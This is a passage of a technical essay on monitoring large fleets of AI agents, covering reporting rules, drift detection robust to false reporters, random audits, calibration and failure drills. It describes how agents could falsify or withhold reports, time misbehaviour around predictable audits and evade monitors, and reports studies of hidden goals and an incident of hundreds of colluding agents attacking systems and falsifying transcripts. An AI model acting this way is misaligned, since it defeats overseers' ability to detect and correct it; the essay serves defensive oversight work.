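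Their alternative is to calculate how much the tasks in each pair delay each other and add these delays to the cost of each decision. On 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, this method's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, compared with 31% for a rule that always asks and 43% for one that searches once before asking. But a policy that ignored the competition between tasks was only 1.2% above the optimum. Competition mattered more in larger groups, and taking it into account reduced the cost by 12% with 48 tasks.

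A case study used GPT-6.1 Sol agents on purchasing tasks, with a scripted person and ten sets of four tasks per setting. When the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, pairwise coordination cost 11% less on average than ignoring the competition. The standard deviation was 27%, so ten sets are too few to establish the size of the saving. The agents completed every step correctly, and the scripted person never got tired or gave a wrong answer.

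The model is also about agents that know they need help. An agent that has drifted may never ask, so an overseer that attends only to questions will neglect the agents it most needs to check. An agent that asks few questions isn't necessarily using the overseer's attention well, either. Wang and colleagues found that an agent with other work to do can be right to ask sooner, since it can keep working while it waits.

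### Automated review and the people it leaves out

The main argument for automating more of the review is the volume of cases. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that AI reviewers will be more effective at scale, and point to security operations centres, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff report burnout. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* also lists, among the failures to expect, oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene. Sending fewer cases to people should help with both problems. Srikumar and Nguyen still want a person to decide hard cases, such as whether an agent that flagged a bank customer made a defensible judgement or a discriminatory one.

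Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that people will be able to decide those cases well. They draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that extended use of AI tools weakens critical thinking and vigilance, and that people tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. They want developers to make users stop and think at certain points, and organisations to rotate reviewers and train them to notice fatigue.

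Much of their evidence is about people using AI for their own work, such as writing essays, rather than reviewing a fleet. The closest study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), interviewed 17 experienced developers about supervising coding agents. The developers settled for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and some, as Mitchell and colleagues note, assumed that an agent would do what its plan described. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and interviews can't measure how many faults the developers missed by taking these shortcuts.

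The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Nobody could read all 450,000 decisions the invented fleet makes each hour, so an overseer has to choose which few cases people see. If software passes on only the transcripts it flags as suspicious, reviewers rarely see normal work and have little to compare a strange transcript with. They also can't discover what the software systematically misses. An overseer could reserve part of the human workload, perhaps five transcripts in every 50, for ordinary work chosen at random, and ask reviewers to reach a verdict before they see the software's. Reviewing ordinary transcripts leaves less time for flagged ones, and none of these studies measures whether the practice it gives reviewers is worth that.

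## Guarding against false or withheld reports

Under send-on-delta, the reporter (the agent itself, or software that reports for it) decides whether to report a change. If it decides wrongly, the overseer may receive only heartbeats, just as it does from a healthy agent when little is happening.

Sometimes the cause is an unintentional measurement error. Suppose the software that computes the behaviour score doesn't count calls to a newly installed tool, and an agent moves all its work to that tool. The measured score stops changing while the true one continues to change. After 25 hours the true score is typically 5 away from the last-reported one, but an estimator that takes silence to mean the score has stayed close to its last-reported value still gives a standard deviation of 0.44. A drift test running beside the agent fails too, because it uses the same measurement. If the whole fleet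 runs the same faulty software, averaging over 10,000 agents may not remove the error.

A compromised agent follows an attacker's instructions, which it may have read in hidden text on a web page, and its reports can take any value. One agent that reports a score 10,000 too high raises the fleet's average by 1, about 250 times the standard error worked out earlier. A compromised agent can also report an ordinary score while it copies files. The age of its newest report then no longer limits how long the overseer's estimate may have been wrong, because that limit requires accurate reports. Acknowledgements and sequence numbers still confirm that reports arrived intact, but they can't confirm that the reports are true.

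An agent may also withhold information for its own reasons, such as a goal acquired in training that the overseer would stop it from pursuing. It could report accurately for months and stay silent only about that goal, so its past accuracy is weak evidence about its next report. Its silence is also no longer evidence of health. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 agents in the invented fleet have drifted and stopped sending state reports, while their heartbeats continue. At any moment, about 22 healthy agents have also been silent for more than five hours, so nearly half the agents on a list of five-hour silences would be withholding reports. A list of eight-hour silences would contain the same 20 and rarely more than one or two healthy agents.

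Such crude withholding is therefore easy to catch when an agent's scores normally fluctuate. But an agent can stay off the list by sending an invented, ordinary-looking report every hour, and agents whose scores barely change are silent for long periods anyway. To catch deception in either case, the overseer needs evidence that the agent doesn't control.

### Where the reporting rule runs

Moving the reporting rule away from the agent makes reports harder to falsify but also changes what the rule can measure. The drawbacks in the table are inferred from how such software works, not measured.

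| Where the rule runs | What it can measure | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent | Plans, reasons, doubts, spare capacity | Errors the agent doesn't recognise, and anything it hides | Tokens for each self-assessment |
| In software around the agent | Model calls and tool calls that pass through it | Reasons, and effects inside outside services | An adapter for each agent framework |
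| At tools and services | Actual reads, changes, payments and messages | Abandoned plans, and actions taken elsewhere | Changes to each service, and reliable agent identities |

Some information about an agent is available only from the agent itself. Gosmar and colleagues, for example, have each agent report whether it is idle, busy or full, because only the agent knows its own capacity. But an attacker who controls an agent also controls what it reports about itself. Self-assessment also uses a lot of tokens. If each agent uses 50 tokens on it after every decision, the hypothetical fleet generates 22.5 million extra tokens an hour.

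Software around the agent can count tool calls without the risk of following instructions hidden in a web page. It needs to run under its own account or on its own machine, because an agent that can edit the software's files can falsify the counts. It also has to see enough of the agent's activity. An adapter that watches only a conversation can reliably tell which agent has the floor but, according to Gosmar and colleagues, can't tell whether a silent agent is waiting for a model, waiting for a tool or stuck. They recommend that an adapter leave a state unreported rather than guess, and that a longer-lived component, such as the hosting platform, report for agents that exist only for a single request.

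A service has the best record of what an agent did to it. If an agent reports three external emails and the mail server sent five, the overseer can detect the discrepancy by comparing the counts, without judging the agent's intentions. This check can also require few messages, because one mail server can send the hourly counts for all 10,000 agents in a single message of about 40 kilobytes. The comparison fails if several agents share an account, and it misses emails sent through another provider. A matching count doesn't show that the emails were harmless.

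For most fleets, the best place for the main reporting rule is the software around the agent, with records from the services the agent uses as a check. The agent's own account can add reasons and doubts, but the overseer shouldn't let it override evidence from the software or the services.

### When sources disagree

The overseer needs a rule for handling contradictions when several sources report on the same agent. ASP, the draft status protocol by Gosmar and colleagues, labels each message with its source. Sources include the supervisor that runs the agent's process, the guardrail that screens its output, the operator responsible for the deployment, and peers, which are other agents that work with it.

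| Dimension | Report from outside | Effect on the agent's own report | What ends the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | The server marks it unreachable, or a supervisor reports a crash | Replaces it | Any new message from the agent |
| Health | A peer reports a problem, such as repeated timeouts | Appears beside it | No rule needed, since both remain visible |
| Governance | A guardrail or operator restricts the agent | Replaces it | A source with equal or higher authority |

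For governance, operators outrank guardrails, and guardrails outrank agents. If a guardrail quarantines an agent for a suspected attack, the agent can't clear the quarantine by reporting that everything is normal. An operator can clear it, but a guardrail can't clear a quarantine that an operator imposed.

The lifecycle rule gives more weight to an agent's own messages. If a supervisor has reported an agent as crashed, the agent's next message replaces that status. This makes sense after a restart, but it could also help an attacker. The health rule stops a compromised peer from making a healthy agent look broken, but it leaves the overseer to settle the disagreement. Gosmar and colleagues haven't decided whether several peers together should be able to overrule an agent, or how many it should take.

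Under ASP, a compromised agent can still send valid heartbeats and false states indefinitely, so checking that it is running can't reveal the compromise. ASP instead limits the damage. The agent can't change restrictions imposed by others, its claims appear beside independent observations, and an operator who quarantines it can revoke its credential. The server then rejects its messages and soon marks it unreachable. This stops the false reports, but the agent may go on acting until something else stops it.

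In the fuller arrangement that Gosmar and colleagues describe, specialised guard agents review a suspect agent, and a coordinating agent compares their alerts before deciding whether to quarantine it. The guards also report their own status. If a guard stops responding, the coordinator should treat the agents that guard was watching as unmonitored and could restrict their permissions until the guard responds again.

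All these rules depend on credentials, which the server uses to tell an operator from an agent. Version 0.1 lets each deployment decide how to issue, limit and revoke them. An agent that obtained an operator's credential could lift its own quarantine. But ASP has the server record the credential behind every message, so investigators could trace the change afterwards.

### Whether models disclose their own violations

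A reporting rule inside the agent would be more useful if models reliably admitted what they had done. In OpenAI's 2025 work on confessions, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to write a separate confession after the main answer. As *Split Personality Training* (2026) summarises it, they rewarded honesty in the confession independently of task performance, and the models rarely failed to confess misbehaviour. If admitting to cheating reduced the task reward, training would encourage models to deny it. Such a confession resembles a report on a fixed schedule, because the model chooses what to confess but not whether to report. Under send-on-delta, an agent must also decide whether a report is due.

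In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether training a model to admit simple mistakes would also lead it to admit a hidden goal. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short dialogues from each, one with a correct answer and one with a false one. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on these 770 dialogues.

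Li and colleagues then gave the model four tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns. In one, it had to plan a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside address. Its instructions included the hidden goal and told it to keep the goal confidential. For each task, they produced 20 transcripts with a hidden goal and 20 without, and they asked each set of questions ten times per transcript.

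| Measure | GPT-4.1 before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of a hidden goal by direct question (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0 | 0.98 |
| Details of the hidden goal recovered, by task | 0% | 28–100% |
| Compliance with system instructions when a user's instruction conflicts | 72% | 61% |

The F1 score combines the share of hidden goals that the model admits with the share of its admissions that are true. The untrained model scored 0, which suggests that asking ordinary agents whether they are hiding something may not reveal it. After training, the model still completed its hidden goals and evaded a monitoring model about as often as before.

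Asking a multiple-choice question followed by more open-ended ones worked best. When the researchers left out the multiple-choice question and asked more openly about the secret goal, the model denied or refused more often. Questions about harm worked less well than direct questions about hidden goals, partly because some goals, such as booking needlessly expensive flights, weren't obviously harmful. An agent that must decide unprompted whether something is worth reporting gets even less help.

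Honesty also can't correct an error the model doesn't recognise. In one variant, Li and colleagues used difficult questions the model consistently got wrong. Training it to give admissions that matched the truth but contradicted its beliefs removed most of the benefit, while using admissions that matched its beliefs restored much of it. Self-disclosure may therefore reveal deliberate concealment, but it offers little protection against honest measurement errors or drift that the agent hasn't noticed.

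The experiment is an easier test than a real fleet. The hidden goals came from written instructions, so the model could repeat what it had read, whereas it may be unable to describe a goal acquired in training. The researchers also note that the instructions to conceal may have been a weak incentive, and that weaker obedience to instructions may explain part of the effect. Models also differ in how much they disclose. Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed up to 40% of the details without this training, while GPT-4.1 disclosed none. In earlier work that Li and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o1 mostly denied harmful actions when asked follow-up questions.

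Even with the good result, questioning a healthy fleet would produce many false leads. Suppose 20 of the 10,000 agents have hidden goals, 97% of those admit it when asked, and 1% of the others wrongly admit to one, which is the upper end of the false-positive rate in the experiment. The overseer would get about 19 true admissions and 100 false ones, more than it could check directly in an hour. The replies alone would use the whole reporting budget for an hour, or about 4% of the budget if the overseer spread the questions over a day. The budget can cover that, so scheduled questions are a better use of self-disclosure than waiting for agents to volunteer.

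The overseer could also question a separate model. When Li and colleagues gave the trained model transcripts from the untrained one, detection fell slightly, recovery of details fell more, and an innocent cover story in the instructions misled the model more often. *Split Personality Training* keeps the honest reporter in additional weights that are switched off while the model does its main work, so training the reporter can't change how the agent behaves. Both designs avoid retraining the agent, but the reporter still depends on a truthful transcript.

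### Detection with a limited number of false reporters

If the overseer can bound the number of false reporters, it can design a drift test that they can't defeat. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) studies K sensors, of which an adversary controls at most M. Engineers call participants "Byzantine" if they may send anything. The adversary knows when the change happens and sees all the honest data. Each sensor has its own CUSUM total.

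The M false reporters can do the most damage by all raising alarms when nothing has changed, or by all staying quiet during a real change. To guard against the first case, a test must require at least M + 1 alarms. In the second case, all of those alarms must come from honest sensors, so the tests work only if the change affects more than M honest sensors. A test based on the largest total, or on a sum that includes it, is unsafe because a single false reporter can trigger it.

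Fellouris and colleagues compare three safe tests:

- The (M + 1)th alarm waits until M + 1 sensors have each crossed a threshold at some time.
- The voting rule requires a set number of sensors, more than M, to be above the threshold at the same moment.
- The low-sum test discards the M largest totals and adds up the rest.

Let γ be the false-alarm interval, I the evidence each affected sensor gains per hour, and B the number of honest sensors that the change affects. When false alarms are very rare,

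delay of the (M + 1)th alarm ≈ ln γ / I,

delay of the low-sum test ≈ ln γ / [(B − M) × I].

The voting rule matches the low-sum test if it requires exactly B votes, but the overseer rarely knows B in advance. If the rule requires only M + 1 votes, it is no faster than the (M + 1)th alarm.

Suppose up to 3 agents in a team of 20 from the invented fleet may report falsely, and all 17 honest ones drift by 0.5 an hour. With one false alarm a week, the formulas give 41 hours for the fourth alarm and 41/14, or about 3 hours, for the low-sum test. The second figure is far too optimistic because healthy agents' totals average about 1 each, so 17 of them add up to about 17, well above the threshold of 5.12 used in the calculation. The overseer would have to raise the threshold considerably, which would remove much of the low-sum test's advantage.

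The simulations by Fellouris and colleagues, which had one false reporter, support choosing among the three rules by the number of honest sensors. Waiting for the second alarm worked best when the honest sensors outnumbered the false one by only one. With more honest sensors, the ranking of the three rules reversed, and the low-sum test worked best.

These tests can detect a widespread change despite sabotage, but they don't identify the saboteurs. If the 20 drifting agents in the invented fleet are also the ones reporting falsely, no honest agent shows the drift, so the test has nothing to detect. Raising the limit M also weakens the guarantee. An overseer who allows for 100 false reporters is no longer guaranteed to detect drift in 100 or fewer honest agents.

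### Agents that share a model

The limit M is most useful when reporters fail independently. Sensors in different places may do so, but agents that share a model can all be fooled by the same hidden instruction, or training can give them all the same reason to withhold reports. The number of false reporters could then jump from none to all 10,000. A shared model also weakens the assumption by Fellouris and colleagues that honest sensors' observations are independent. Independence makes it very unlikely that many honest sensors cross a threshold together by chance, but a harmless shift in workload could push hundreds of similar agents across at once.

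One response is to count alarms by model instead of by agent. Fellouris and colleagues also describe a test that combines the data within each of 2M + 1 groups and waits for alarms from M + 1 groups. With three unrelated models, each treated as a group, and M = 1, the overseer would wait for alarms from two groups. This protects against one group whose reports are all false, but it also ignores drift confined to one model, which is what a bad update to that model would cause. An alarm from a single group should therefore prompt direct checks, even though it doesn't prove that anything has changed. The method doesn't work if the whole fleet runs one model, because there is no second group to compare.

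An event in July 2026 is evidence that large numbers of agents can act together. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on agents that it meant to keep apart. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated with one another, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents compromised parts of both companies' systems and obtained limited private data. Most of the activity came from agents running on one internal model, but agents running on a second OpenAI model also took part, so agents running on different models from one developer may still fail together.

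In a fleet of 10,000, a group of 700 would far exceed a limit of 100 false reporters. The agents also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, so an overseer who checks an agent should compare its transcript with records the agent couldn't have changed. METR's figures are limited because its investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they called often unreliable, and their data lacked a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims in a heading that the safeguards on the company's public systems would have detected the incident, but OpenAI had not applied the same level of safeguards to these tests. Neither METR nor OpenAI tested a scheme in which agents report their own state.

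### Random audits

A random audit is a direct check whose target the overseer draws by lot. It can find a false reporter without any help from the agents' reports. Let k of n agents be drifting silently, let the overseer audit a agents an hour, and let q be the chance that an audit recognises the drift. Then

chance of finding at least one in an hour ≈ 1 − (1 − aq/n)ᵏ.

If 20 of 10,000 agents are drifting, and auditors check 100 agents at random each hour and always recognize drift, the chance of finding at least one drifting agent in a given hour is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The first discovery takes five and a half hours on average.

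| Chance that an audit recognises drift | At least one found within 1 hour | At least one found within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18% | 99% |
| 50% | 10% | 91% |
| 10% | 2% | 38% |

The table assumes that each audit has an independent chance of detecting drift. If the auditors don't know what the drift looks like, they may miss it every time. For example, it takes about 200 decisions to detect a doubled refusal rate, so an audit that reads only the latest ten would almost certainly miss it. Audits also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flag 1% of the healthy agents they check, they produce about one false flag an hour and one true flag every five hours.

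A lottery takes much longer to find every drifting agent than to find the first. If every audit of a drifting agent recognised the drift, a lottery would take about 360 hours on average to find all 20. Strict rotation would find them within 100 hours, so it is the better method when agents don't adapt to being checked. But an agent that knows the rotation timetable can misbehave for 99 hours and behave for the hundredth, when it is audited. Under a lottery, an agent that misbehaved for 99 hours would have a 63% chance of being audited during that time.

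Game theorists have studied this problem since the early 1960s, when Melvin Dresher analysed inspections under arms control agreements. In a small version of his game, an inspector has one inspection to use over two periods, and the other side can violate the agreement at most once. After the first period, the potential violator learns whether the inspection has taken place. If the inspector always inspects in the same period, the violator can succeed by acting in the other one.

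Let the inspector gain 1 for catching a violation, lose 1 for missing one and get 0 if there is no violation. If the inspector visits at the first opportunity with probability p, an immediate violation gives the inspector an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If the violator waits, it can act safely whenever the inspector has already visited, so the inspector averages −p. The two are equal at p = 1/3, where the average loss is 1/3 instead of 1. The improvement comes entirely from unpredictability, since the number of inspections hasn't changed.

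In 1966 Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can do better still by committing to a strategy and announcing it. For a fleet, this means that the overseer can publish the audit rate while keeping each draw secret. If an undetected violation is worth g to the agent and detection costs it L, an audit probability of p deters the violation when

p ≥ g / (g + L).

With a 1% chance of an audit each hour, deterring a violation that lasts one hour requires a penalty at least 99 times the gain. If the violation lasts 24 hours, the chance of an audit reaches 21%, and a penalty of about four times the gain is enough.

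Audits that look back over the past 24 hours give a one-hour violation the same 21% chance of discovery, as long as the records survive. However, they give the overseer more to read. A hundred such audits cover 108,000 decisions, about a quarter of what the fleet produces in an hour, so software has to do most of the reading.

It isn't clear that penalties deter AI agents. A faulty reporter doesn't choose to misreport, and an attacker may not care whether the overseer shuts down one compromised agent. A model might avoid behaviour that leads to its withdrawal or retraining, but the experiments on self-disclosure didn't test that. Unpredictable audits help even if they don't deter violations, because they can catch a violation at any time. To keep audits unpredictable, the overseer should randomly select which agents to audit on a system that agents can't read, and start each audit without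 warning. It can give high-stakes agents a higher chance of being audited, provided that no agent's chance is zero.

Random audits also compete with checks triggered by alarms. In the earlier example, checking silent agents and flagged decisions left about six checks an hour. If the overseer used those six for random audits, its chance of reaching at least one of the 20 drifting agents would fall from 18% to 1.2% an hour. An attacker could cause this by making a few compromised agents raise alarms. Reserving 20 checks an hour for random audits, regardless of alarms, gives a 62% chance of finding at least one drifting agent within a day.

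Audits work best against large groups, which are also the most likely to exceed a fixed limit on false reporters. If 700 of the 10,000 agents were acting together, 100 random audits an hour would reach at least one of them in 99.9% of hours. The overseer could then use its remaining checks on agents that share a model, server or line of communication with that agent.

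## Testing whether the scheme would notice a real change

Random audits can reveal faults in the agents, but the monitoring scheme can also fail. If an alarm stops working, the overseer sees no alerts, just as with a healthy fleet. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents this problem in a personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs and 827 automated checks. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 failures that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. People discovered about 70% of them by looking at the system's output. One monitoring script had not worked for seven days, and 67 checks had run empty commands for months. Wu operates the system and wrote the draft with an AI model's help. The figures exclude any failures that nobody has found yet.

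### Replaying full records

The easiest test to run uses records of real work. The overseer could pick 200 of the invented fleet's 10,000 agents at random and have their hosts keep full records for a week, which would cover about 7,560 decisions per agent. Software then applies the reporting rule after each decision in order and gives the overseer's estimator only the reports the rule would have sent. Because the software also has the full record, it can compare every estimate with the true score.

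| Measure | How to calculate it | Expected result with δ = 1 and no lost reports |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Average squared difference between estimate and recorded score | About 0.19 |
| Age of incorrect information | Time since the estimate was last within 1 of the recorded score | 0 |
| Messages used | Reports per agent per hour | About 0.85 |
| Missed changes | Changes that reviewers find in the records but the estimates don't show | Unknown in advance |

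The first and third figures account for the fact that the software compares scores only after each decision. If the replay gives three reports an hour instead, the agents are more volatile than the overseer assumed. Replay is a rare chance to measure the age of incorrect information. The software can also delete 1% of the reports at random and measure how long the resulting errors last.

To find changes that the scheme misses, people should read some of the records and mark changes in behaviour without seeing the scores. A replay can't reveal behaviour that the score leaves out if the same software computes both the reported score and the recorded one. The overseer should also choose the threshold δ using half of the agents and test it on the other half, since a threshold usually performs best on the data used to choose it.

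This kind of replay doesn't rerun the agents, so it can't show how they would have responded if the overseer had stepped in. Richard and colleagues describe a fuller method that reruns an agent with recorded model responses and tool results instead of live ones. It can reproduce a failure for diagnosis, but it covers only the interactions that the recording software captured.

### Setting alarm levels from normal data

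The alarm thresholds worked out for the CUSUM test assume that changes are independent and follow a bell curve. An overseer who doubts this can run the test on normal data and raise the threshold until false alarms are rare enough.

For the fleet to have one false alarm a week, each agent's test should raise one every 1.68 million hours on average. The 200 recorded agents supply only 33,600 agent-hours, or 2% of that. The whole fleet supplies 1.68 million agent-hours a week, so the overseer could run the test alongside every agent for ten weeks and investigate each alarm. At the target rate, this would produce about ten false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a third.

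The normal data must also match how the test works in use. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) shows how a mismatch can ruin an alarm. Its monitor turns an agent's written reasoning into vectors (lists of numbers that represent meaning). It then measures the angle between the average vector from an approved reference period and the average of the agent's latest 100 vectors. For the highest-risk agents, the reference contains 500 vectors.

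Even without drift, the two averages differ by chance, so the alarm level depends on how large the chance differences are. One common method splits the 500 reference vectors into halves, measures the difference between the halves, and repeats this many times. The typical squared difference is then proportional to

1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008.

But the monitor compares 500 vectors with 100, which gives

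1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012.

When the scheme is in use, normal differences are therefore 50% larger than they were in the calibration. With 128 numbers per vector, chance differences vary little around their typical size, so nearly all sound agents exceed the alarm level. In the simulation, sound high-risk agents exceeded it about 90% of the time, compared with an intended false-alarm rate of 5%.

Narayanan and Nagaraj corrected this by drawing random samples of 500 and 100 from the reference data 1,000 times and setting the level from the differences between the two samples. All ten sound agents then passed, and the monitor flagged all seven drifting ones. For the lowest-risk agents, which had only 50 reference vectors, the faulty method had instead set the level more than twice as high as it should have been, and one drifting agent got only a mild warning.

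The experiment is good evidence about calibration but weak evidence about the monitor. It had 17 simulated agents, used synthetic vectors instead of real reasoning, and ran with a single random seed. The inserted drift was large, between 3.3 and 8.3 times the alarm level. Given the false-alarm rates chosen for each risk tier, there was about a 55% chance that all ten sound agents would pass, so their passing doesn't establish that those rates were correct. A 5% false-alarm rate would also be far too high for the invented fleet. If the monitor evaluated each agent once every 100 decisions, it would raise about 225 false alarms an hour, more than twice the number of direct checks available.

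A reference can also be misleading because it describes the wrong behaviour. Narayanan and Nagaraj require it to cover the agent's whole range of tasks, including unusual and hostile inputs, and they require people to review at least 10% of it. When the underlying model changes, they suspend the agent until it has a new reference. Suspending 10,000 agents at once may be impractical, so an overseer could collect the new reference from test copies before switching the fleet to the new model.

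Richard and colleagues also mention the option of keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent and periodically giving it a sample of live inputs. If the live agent and the copy both change their behaviour, the likely cause is the workload. If only the live agent changes, the cause is more likely to be something it has accumulated, such as its memory. The comparison requires continued access to the original model, which a company that rents its models may not have.

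### Inserting known drift

After calibration, the overseer can insert drift with a known start and measure how long the scheme takes to detect it. The simplest way is to add the drift to recorded scores, which is harmless and easy to repeat thousands of times. A more demanding test changes the behaviour of a test copy of an agent, for instance by altering its instructions. This checks whether the score reflects the change as well as whether the alarm responds to the score.

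The drills should vary in size, speed and share of the fleet. Suppose the overseer inserts total changes of 1, 5 and 20 points, either at once or over a week, in one agent, 100 agents or all 10,000. The overseer should expect the scheme to miss some of these 18 combinations. A healthy agent's score typically moves by 13 points in a week, so no test could reliably detect one extra point spread over that week in a single agent.

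The CUSUM test designed for a drift of 0.5 an hour would usually miss a sudden jump of 20 in one agent's score, even though anyone could see it on a graph. Because the test is tuned to steady movement, the jump adds only about 10 to its total, and the alarm threshold is 14.3. The overseer needs a separate alarm for large jumps, and might never discover this if every drill inserted only gradual drift.

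The results must also include drills in which the drift goes undetected. At 0.5 an hour, the test takes about 115 hours on average to flag a single agent, so if each drill lasts 100 hours, about half will end without an alarm. Averaging only the successful drills would give a delay below 100 hours and make the scheme look faster than it is. If the drills run until an alarm, individual delays vary by about 43 hours, so 20 drills are enough to estimate the average to within about 10 hours.

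Before counting an undetected fault as a miss, the overseer should confirm that the inserted fault took effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, built a collection of 250 runs with inserted faults and 25 clean runs, covering five applications and ten types of fault. They compared each faulty run with a clean run on the same input. For a looping fault, they required at least three identical tool calls. Some faults were still hard to see. When they delayed a message between agents by 15 seconds, the measured change ranged from 3 seconds faster to 26 seconds slower, because the receiving agent's working time also varied. They kept these cases, which makes the collection a fairer test than one with only obvious faults.

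The best model tested, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named the correct type of fault in only 24.8% of cases, even though it had a structured record of the whole run. This isn't a detection rate, because naming a fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong. Adding the matching clean run raised the identification rate for oversized tool responses by up to 55 percentage points. It didn't solve the problem of recognising when a guardrail had let a forbidden request through, because that requires knowing the policy as well as having a normal run for comparison.

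Matching the inputs also prevents a detector from succeeding for the wrong reason. *DriftNet* (2026), which tests a detector of hostile instructions, reports a flaw in its own synthetic data. Each run took place in one of several invented settings, and the setting alone was enough to classify 86.9% of test runs correctly, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the most common class. The runs also averaged fewer than six steps, so the results don't apply to gradual drift in agents that work for days.

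Software can help keep the timing exact. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) inserts faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and marks each fault in the same record as the affected step. Overseers can calculate the delay from these markers, but must remove the markers from the detector's input, as Zhang and colleagues did.

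### Cutting links and stopping reporters

Failure drills test whether the overseer interprets silence correctly. Network emulators such as NetEm, which Zhou and colleagues list among earlier testing tools, can lose, delay, duplicate and corrupt messages on real connections. The overseer should test at least three cases separately:

- Cut an agent's link while the agent keeps working. The overseer should mark its state as stale and let the uncertainty grow.
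- Drop a known share of reports. Sequence numbers should reveal the gaps, and acknowledgements should bring most of the missing states up to date after the agent's next decision.
- Stop the reporter but leave the agent and its link running. The heartbeats should stop too.

An alarm alone isn't enough to pass, because the correct response depends on the cause.

The overseer can also check its probability estimates without causing any failures. In the version of the fleet without heartbeats, an agent that has been silent for five hours has an estimated 27% chance of having failed. About 37 agents an hour reach that point, so checking all of them for a day gives about 880 cases, enough to measure the share that have failed to within about three percentage points. If 40% have failed, the overseer has misjudged either the failure rate or the volatility of the scores.

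Some drills have to run on the live system. In one of Wu's incidents, a component spent five days in a fallback mode because it looked for a file in the wrong places. The unit tests passed throughout because their test files followed the same wrong assumption. Wu now deliberately breaks the system to confirm that each check raises an alarm. For a fleet, that should include stopping the alarm software and triggering many reports at once to see how the queue handles overload.

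### How many drills are enough

If the scheme misses a share p of changes, the chance that it detects all of n independent ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 299,

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05.

It takes about 300 drills without a miss to claim, at 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1%. With one miss, it takes about 473 drills in total.

The drill also needs a deadline after which a late alarm counts as a miss. In the single-agent drill with a drift of 0.5 an hour, about 4% of alarms would take longer than 200 hours even if everything worked as designed. A 1% miss rate is achievable only if the deadline is about 250 hours.

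The result covers only the kinds of drift in the drills, in the proportions used. If the overseer spreads 300 drills across the 18 combinations, each gets about 17, which is only enough to show that the miss rate for that combination is below about 16%. Showing a rate below 1% for every combination would take 5,400 drills. Wu's experience suggests the claim may not hold for new faults. In a review of 15 incidents, the automated checks had prevented none beforehand, though after the repairs they could block 87% from recurring.

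It is also hard to make drills independent. If the overseer gives the same altered instruction to ten copies of an agent, they may all succeed or fail together and so count as only one drill. A drill that shifts the whole fleet also counts once, however many agents it affects, so running 300 such drills at one a day would take ten months. Most fleet-wide drills will therefore have to use recorded data.

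Old results also lose value as the fleet changes. Mirto and colleagues argue that evidence about agents needs expiry conditions, which specify the changes that make it invalid and what to test again. For this scheme, those changes should include a new model, a new tool, a changed scoring method and a large shift in workload.

### Keeping a full record on each host

Even when an alarm is correct, the overseer has only a few short reports to explain it. Each agent's host can solve this by keeping a full record for a limited time and uploading it only after an alarm.

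*The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called Hindsight that does this for large web services. Every machine writes detailed records of each request to its own memory. When software detects a symptom such as an error or an unusually slow response, it triggers collection. A coordinator follows links left by the request to find every other machine that handled it, and each machine uploads its part. If no trigger comes, the machine eventually overwrites the record. During overload, all machines discard their records of the same low-priority requests, so the records of the remaining requests are complete.

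The Hindsight paper compared its method with two common ones on a simulated application of 93 services, in which 1% of requests were unusual cases worth keeping.

| Method | Unusual cases captured in full | Highest network use |
|---|---|---|
| Record 1% of requests, chosen in advance | About 1% | 1.4 MB per second |
| Send every record to a central collector, then filter | Nearly 100% at 1,000 requests per second, 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB per second |
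| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load tested | 2.6 MB per second |

Hindsight recorded every request while reducing the application's peak capacity by less than 3.5%. But its default 1 GB of memory per machine held only about one minute of records. With 100 MB, it captured over 90% of the unusual cases if the trigger came within 3 seconds, but under 20% if it came after 6.4 seconds.

An overseer looking for gradual drift needs days of records. AI agents make decisions slowly, so a modest amount of storage can cover that period. If each decision in the invented fleet produces 50 kB of records, 1 GB holds about 18 days of one agent's work, well beyond the average detection delay of 115 hours. If each decision produces 1 MB, perhaps because the agent works with screenshots, 1 GB holds only 22 hours.

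If the alarm comes after the host has overwritten its record of the start of the drift, the overseer can still see how the agent behaves now, but not which instruction, tool result or memory started the change, or the details of the agent's early actions. The last few reports may help to date the change but not to explain it, and the overseer may be unable to tell which customers or files the agent affected. Investigators also lose the part of the record they would most want for later replay tests.

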